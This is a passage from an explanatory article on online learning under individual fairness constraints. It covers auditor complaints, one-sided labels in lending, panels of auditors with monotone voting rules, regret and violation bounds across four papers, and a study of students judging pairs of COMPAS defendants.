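Exponential weights must compute every hypothesis's errors in every round, which is impractical for large classes. Bechavod and colleagues therefore give a second, oracle-efficient version, based on a 2016 algorithm by Syrgkanis and colleagues called Context-FTPL (FTPL is short for "follow the perturbed leader"). The algorithm adds invented people with random weights to the past data, then uses the oracle to find the hypothesis with the lowest total error. The random weights prevent an adversary from predicting exactly which hypothesis the oracle will return.

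The invented people come from a *separator set*, a list of people in which any two hypotheses classify at least one person differently. The learner must have this set in advance, and the bounds grow with its size.

Each call to the oracle returns a single yes-or-no hypothesis, but the auditor needs probabilities. The learner therefore repeats the procedure T times in each of the T rounds and uses an even mixture of the results as its policy. A million rounds take a trillion oracle calls, which is a lot of computation even though the running time is polynomial, as oracle-efficiency requires. The method's regret and number of violations both grow like T^(7/9), slightly faster than T^(3/4).

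The faster version also assumes a weaker adversary, who can use everything that happened in earlier rounds but must choose the next people without seeing the current policy. The sampled mixture differs slightly from the ideal distribution it approximates. An adversary who saw the mixture could look for people on whom the difference was unusually large, and the proof cannot rule this out when there are infinitely many possible people. The auditor can still see the policy, because the auditor has at most k² + 1 possible responses (any ordered pair, or no complaint) and the proof can cover them all.

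### Comparisons within a round

The auditor compares only people who arrive in the same round. If Ana arrives in March and a pupil with an identical record arrives in May, the school can give them very different probabilities without a violation. With two pupils per round, a million rounds bring two million pupils, who form about two trillion pairs. The auditor examines one million of these pairs, or about one in two million.

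Gillen and colleagues also applied fairness only within each round, for two reasons. First, a learner should be able to improve without being bound by choices it made when it had almost no information. Second, they note that if fairness applied across rounds, no algorithm could guarantee both vanishing average regret and a sublinear number of violations. Larger rounds would let the auditor compare more pairs, but the violation bound grows in proportion to the round size, k.

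The auditor must also see the learner's probabilities. A positive prediction for Ana and a negative one for Ben could both come from a probability of 0.5, so the auditor cannot identify a violation from the decisions alone. Bechavod and colleagues leave the case of an auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions to future work.

### Fairness towards new people

Once training ends, the school can use one fixed policy for everyone, so a pupil's treatment no longer depends on when they arrive. Bechavod and colleagues analyse the *average policy*, which gives each person the average of the probabilities that the T training policies assign to them. They assume that people arrive independently from one fixed distribution, both during training and afterwards.

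With high probability, the average policy then satisfies

|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) + α + λ

for all but a share λ of random pairs, where λ shrinks like T^(−1/8). Its error rate exceeds that of the best policy that is fair to all pairs by an amount that shrinks like T^(−1/4). For the oracle-efficient version, these rates are T^(−1/9) and T^(−2/9).

The extra allowance λ is necessary because averaging policies can spread unfairness to more pairs. Suppose each of 1,000 policies mistreats a different 0.1% of pairs and comes very close to the permitted limit on the rest. For any pair, the one policy that mistreats it can push the average just over the limit, so the average policy may be slightly unfair to every pair.

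A pair can exceed the limit by more than q/T, however, only if at least q of the T policies mistreated it. If the shares of pairs mistreated by each policy add up to S, at most S/q of all pairs can have been mistreated q or more times. The bound on violations during training keeps S to about T^(3/4), so choosing q = T^(7/8) makes both the extra allowance, q/T, and the share of pairs mistreated that often about T^(−1/8).

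This convergence is very slow: ignoring constants, λ = 0.01 requires 10^16 rounds. As Bechavod and colleagues report, Rothblum and Yona proved in 2018 that a policy that is fair on every pair in a random sample is nearly fair on new pairs too, with λ shrinking like the sample size to the power −1/4. At that rate, λ = 0.01 would require about 10^8 people. But Rothblum and Yona assumed that the learner knows d and can check any policy against any pair in the sample. In the 2020 model, the learner can't tell from a complaint about Ana and Ben whether a policy that treats them more equally would be fair to them. The NeurIPS version claimed the −1/4 rate even with an auditor, but it relied on the faulty violation bound.

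The guarantee also concerns random pairs, most of which may be too dissimilar for the fairness rule to matter. If only 2% of pairs are similar enough to restrict the school's policy, the school could treat all of them unfairly and still meet a guarantee with λ = 0.02.

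## What if both outcomes and fairness complaints are limited?

Many lenders face both limits because they see repayment only from their own borrowers and nobody can tell them how similar two applicants are. Bechavod and Roth showed in 2023 that a learner in this position can keep its regret and its number of unfair rounds sublinear. Wu did not co-author that paper or its 2024 successor, but both extend the model in Wu's 2020 paper. The new guarantees are weaker than those for a learner that sees every label.

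### Why the two methods cannot simply be joined

The 2020 algorithm needs every person's label, and a lender has labels only for the people it accepts.

Accepting everyone at first, as the 2019 algorithm does, would supply labels but no complaints. A lender that accepts everyone treats all applicants the same, so the auditor has nothing to report.

Exploring in smaller amounts can also hide unfairness from the auditor. Suppose two very similar applicants each have a 20% chance of a loan. If the lender raises one applicant's chance to 60% to find out whether that person repays, it creates a fairness violation. It could instead accept everyone with probability 0.1 and otherwise follow its usual policy, but this shrinks every difference in treatment by a tenth. A difference of 0.32 becomes 0.288, so an auditor who objects only to differences above 0.3 never tells the lender that its usual policy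 is unfair.

The lender also cannot run one learner for accuracy and another for fairness and combine their outputs. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) points out that auditors react only to the policy in use, so their complaints may not apply to any other policy.

### A panel that can disagree

In the model of Bechavod and Roth, k applicants arrive in each round, and an adversary may choose them. The learner sees their features, draws one hypothesis from its policy and applies it to all of them. It then sees the labels of only those it accepted. A panel of auditors inspects the probabilities that the policy gave to all k applicants, including the rejected ones, so the missing labels do not prevent any complaints.

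The panel reports a pair when at least a set share of its members object to it. Suppose three auditors judge the distance between Ana and Ben to be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the tolerance α is 0.1. They object when the difference in probabilities exceeds 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. If a report requires two objections, the panel reports the pair exactly when the middle auditor objects, which is when the difference exceeds 0.3.

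Bechavod and Roth proved that in every such panel, one auditor's judgement is decisive for each pair, whatever policy the learner uses. The decisive auditor can differ between pairs, so the panel behaves like a single auditor whose distances come from several people. The 2020 model already allowed for such an auditor because it did not require the distances to be consistent with one another.

The share of auditors who must object also affects accuracy. If one objection is enough, the strictest auditor decides every pair, and adding auditors can only narrow the permitted differences. The learner is then compared with a policy that no auditor on any panel would object to in any round. With a large and varied panel, that policy may be little more accurate than a coin toss.

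### From complaints and missing labels to a bandit problem

As in the 2020 paper, the learner first turns each complaint into C copies of the two people with made-up labels. It then replaces the losses with ones it can calculate without the missing labels. Each new loss is half the corresponding loss in the 2019 paper, so every rejection has a loss of 1/2.

The result is a *contextual combinatorial semi-bandit* problem, in which the learner uses a single hypothesis to make several decisions at once about people with different features. It observes the loss from each decision it made, whereas an ordinary bandit learner would observe only the total.

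Bechavod and Roth apply two existing algorithms to this problem. One is Exp2, a relative of exponential weights. Its regret grows like C^(3/2) × √T, compared with C√T when the learner sees all labels. As in the corrected 2020 proof, the bound on violations includes a term of order T/C. Setting C to T^(1/5) balances this term with the regret, so both regret and violations are at most of order T^(4/5).

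Like exponential weights, Exp2 is impractical for large classes. The oracle-efficient alternative has a bound of T^(41/45) for both quantities. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, T^(4/5) is about 63,000 and T^(41/45) is about 293,000.

Like the efficient algorithm of Bechavod and colleagues, this one draws T hypotheses in each round and shows the auditors the hypotheses' average. The 2020 guarantee held only against a weaker adversary, and Bechavod and Roth removed that restriction.

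### Monotone rules

Bechavod extended these results to any *monotone* rule for combining auditors' opinions. Under a monotone rule, an extra objection can never turn a reported violation into an unreported one.

Suppose a panel has an ethicist and two credit analysts, and it reports a pair if the ethicist objects or both analysts do. This rule is monotone, although it isn't a simple majority vote. If the panel instead reported a pair only when exactly one member objected, the rule would not be monotone, because a second objection would stop the pair from being reported.

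A monotone rule also makes one auditor decisive for each pair. As the difference in treatment grows, the auditors object in order from strictest to most lenient. Suppose the two analysts put the distance between two applicants at 0.1 and 0.3, and the ethicist puts it at 0.4. The panel's verdict changes when the second analyst objects. If the difference keeps growing, the ethicist objects too, but that cannot reverse the verdict.

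Panels can make the auditors' work harder. A single auditor has to name only one unfairly treated pair, but members of a panel may have to list every pair they object to. Suppose three auditors review Ana, Ben and Carl, and two objections are necessary:

| Auditor | Objects to | Reports, if allowed only one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana–Ben, Ana–Carl | Ana–Ben |
| 2 | Ana–Ben, Ben–Carl | Ben–Carl |
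| 3 | Ana–Carl, Ben–Carl | Ana–Carl |

Every pair has two objectors, but no pair gets two reports, so the panel would miss all three violations.

With full labels, Bechavod's oracle-efficient algorithm has a bound of T^(3/4) for both regret and violations. This matches the slow exponential-weights algorithm from the 2020 paper and improves on the T^(7/9) of its efficient version. With one-sided labels, the bound is T^(5/6) for both, which is better than the earlier efficient algorithm's T^(41/45) but slightly higher than Exp2's rate.

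The new algorithm adds a penalty for each complaint directly to the loss, instead of adding copies of people to the data. It also needs fewer calls to the oracle, because it approximates its policy only for the k people present. The auditors apply a slightly lower tolerance to make up for the approximation error. The reduction in calls can be modest in practice. By the formula in Bechavod's March 2024 preprint, a learner with full labels, two people per round, a million rounds, a fairness gap of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure would need about 116,000 calls per round, compared with a million before.

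The regret bounds in that preprint were also lower, at √T with full labels and T^(2/3) with one-sided labels, while the violation bounds were the same. The main text of the published paper has the higher regret bounds and no explanation for the change, so the higher bounds are safer to cite.

Even the published bounds guarantee nothing for a very long time. Consider an example with two people per round, 1,000 hypotheses, a fairness gap of 0.1 and a separator set of ten people, the smallest possible for that many hypotheses. If the theorems' unspecified constant is 1, the bound on violations falls below the number of rounds only after about 4 billion rounds with full labels, or about 15 quadrillion with one-sided labels.

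### The four papers compared

The table gives growth rates in T, without constants or logarithms. For the 2020 paper, it uses the bounds from the April 2022 correction.

| Paper | Hidden from the learner | Fairness notion | How people arrive | Regret bound | Fairness bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 paper | Labels of rejected people | False positive rates of two groups within γ | One per round, at random from a fixed population | √T | Disparity of at most γ + T^(−1/4) in every round, with high probability |
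| 2020 paper, corrected | Similarity measure d | Individual fairness, one auditor | k per round, possibly chosen by an adversary | T^(3/4); efficient version T^(7/9) | Violations in at most T^(3/4) rounds; efficient version T^(7/9) |
| Bechavod and Roth | d and labels of rejected people | Individual fairness, panel with a required share of objections | k per round, possibly chosen by an adversary | T^(4/5); efficient version T^(41/45) | Violations in at most T^(4/5) rounds; efficient version T^(41/45) |
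| Bechavod | d, with or without labels of rejected people | Individual fairness, panel with any monotone rule | k per round, possibly chosen by an adversary | T^(3/4) with full labels; T^(5/6) with one-sided labels | Violations in at most T^(3/4) rounds with full labels; T^(5/6) with one-sided labels |

The fairness bounds in the last column measure different things. The 2019 paper limits the size of the disparity in every round. The other three limit how many rounds contain a violation but not how serious it is, so a round in which the learner gives two identical applicants probabilities of 1 and 0 counts the same as one in which it barely exceeds the tolerance. The later papers therefore replace the 2019 guarantee with a long-run one, rather than extending it to individuals, and this allows them to use weaker assumptions about who arrives.

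### Can people act as auditors?

All the results with auditors assume that someone can reliably recognise unfair treatment. For *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), Jung, Kearns, Wu and colleagues collected some evidence on how people make such judgements.

They recruited 43 undergraduates and showed each one 50 randomly chosen pairs of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had gathered the records to analyse COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and type of charge, but not whether the person was arrested again within two years. For each pair, the students said whether an algorithm should treat the two people equally, without any guidance on what fairness meant.

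The students produced 1,432 constraints, an average of 33 each. For each student, Jung and colleagues looked for the most accurate classifier that satisfied that student's constraints. Without constraints, the error rate was 32%. The strictest sets of constraints raised it to 50%, no better than random guessing.

The classifier generally made more errors when students specified more equal-treatment constraints, with a correlation of about 0.69. But even among students with about 16 constraints each, error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points when the classifier's probabilities could differ by up to 0.3 within a constrained pair. Some students' constraints allowed a large reduction in unfairness for a small loss of accuracy, while for others the classifier could do little better than mix its most accurate rule with random guesses.

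These differences suggest that the choice of auditor could matter a great deal. However, they don't directly measure disagreement, because the students judged random pairs and some of the variation may come from which pairs each student saw.

Jung and colleagues also treated all the students as one panel and allowed the classifier to break any of the constraints. The classifier could match the unconstrained error rate while breaking roughly a quarter of them. A panel rule that ignores isolated objections might therefore avoid much of the accuracy loss from giving every member a veto, although the study did not test such rules.

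The students' judgements also partly overlapped with group fairness. Classifiers that followed the students' constraints more closely tended to have a smaller gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants. The link was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups.

Jung and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that the students were not people COMPAS affected. The students' task was also easier than an auditor's, because they compared two records and answered yes or no, whereas an auditor has to inspect a policy's probabilities and decide whether a difference is too large. A round with 20 applicants has 190 pairs to consider. Even with two applicants per round, a million rounds would take 20,000 auditors if each judged 50 pairs, as the students did.

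Bechavod and Roth suggest rotating the members of the panel, partly because people can review only a limited number of decisions. The theory allows this, since d can change in every round. But the benchmark policy has to satisfy the panels from all T rounds, so the more the panels' standards differ, the fewer accurate policies remain for the learner to match.
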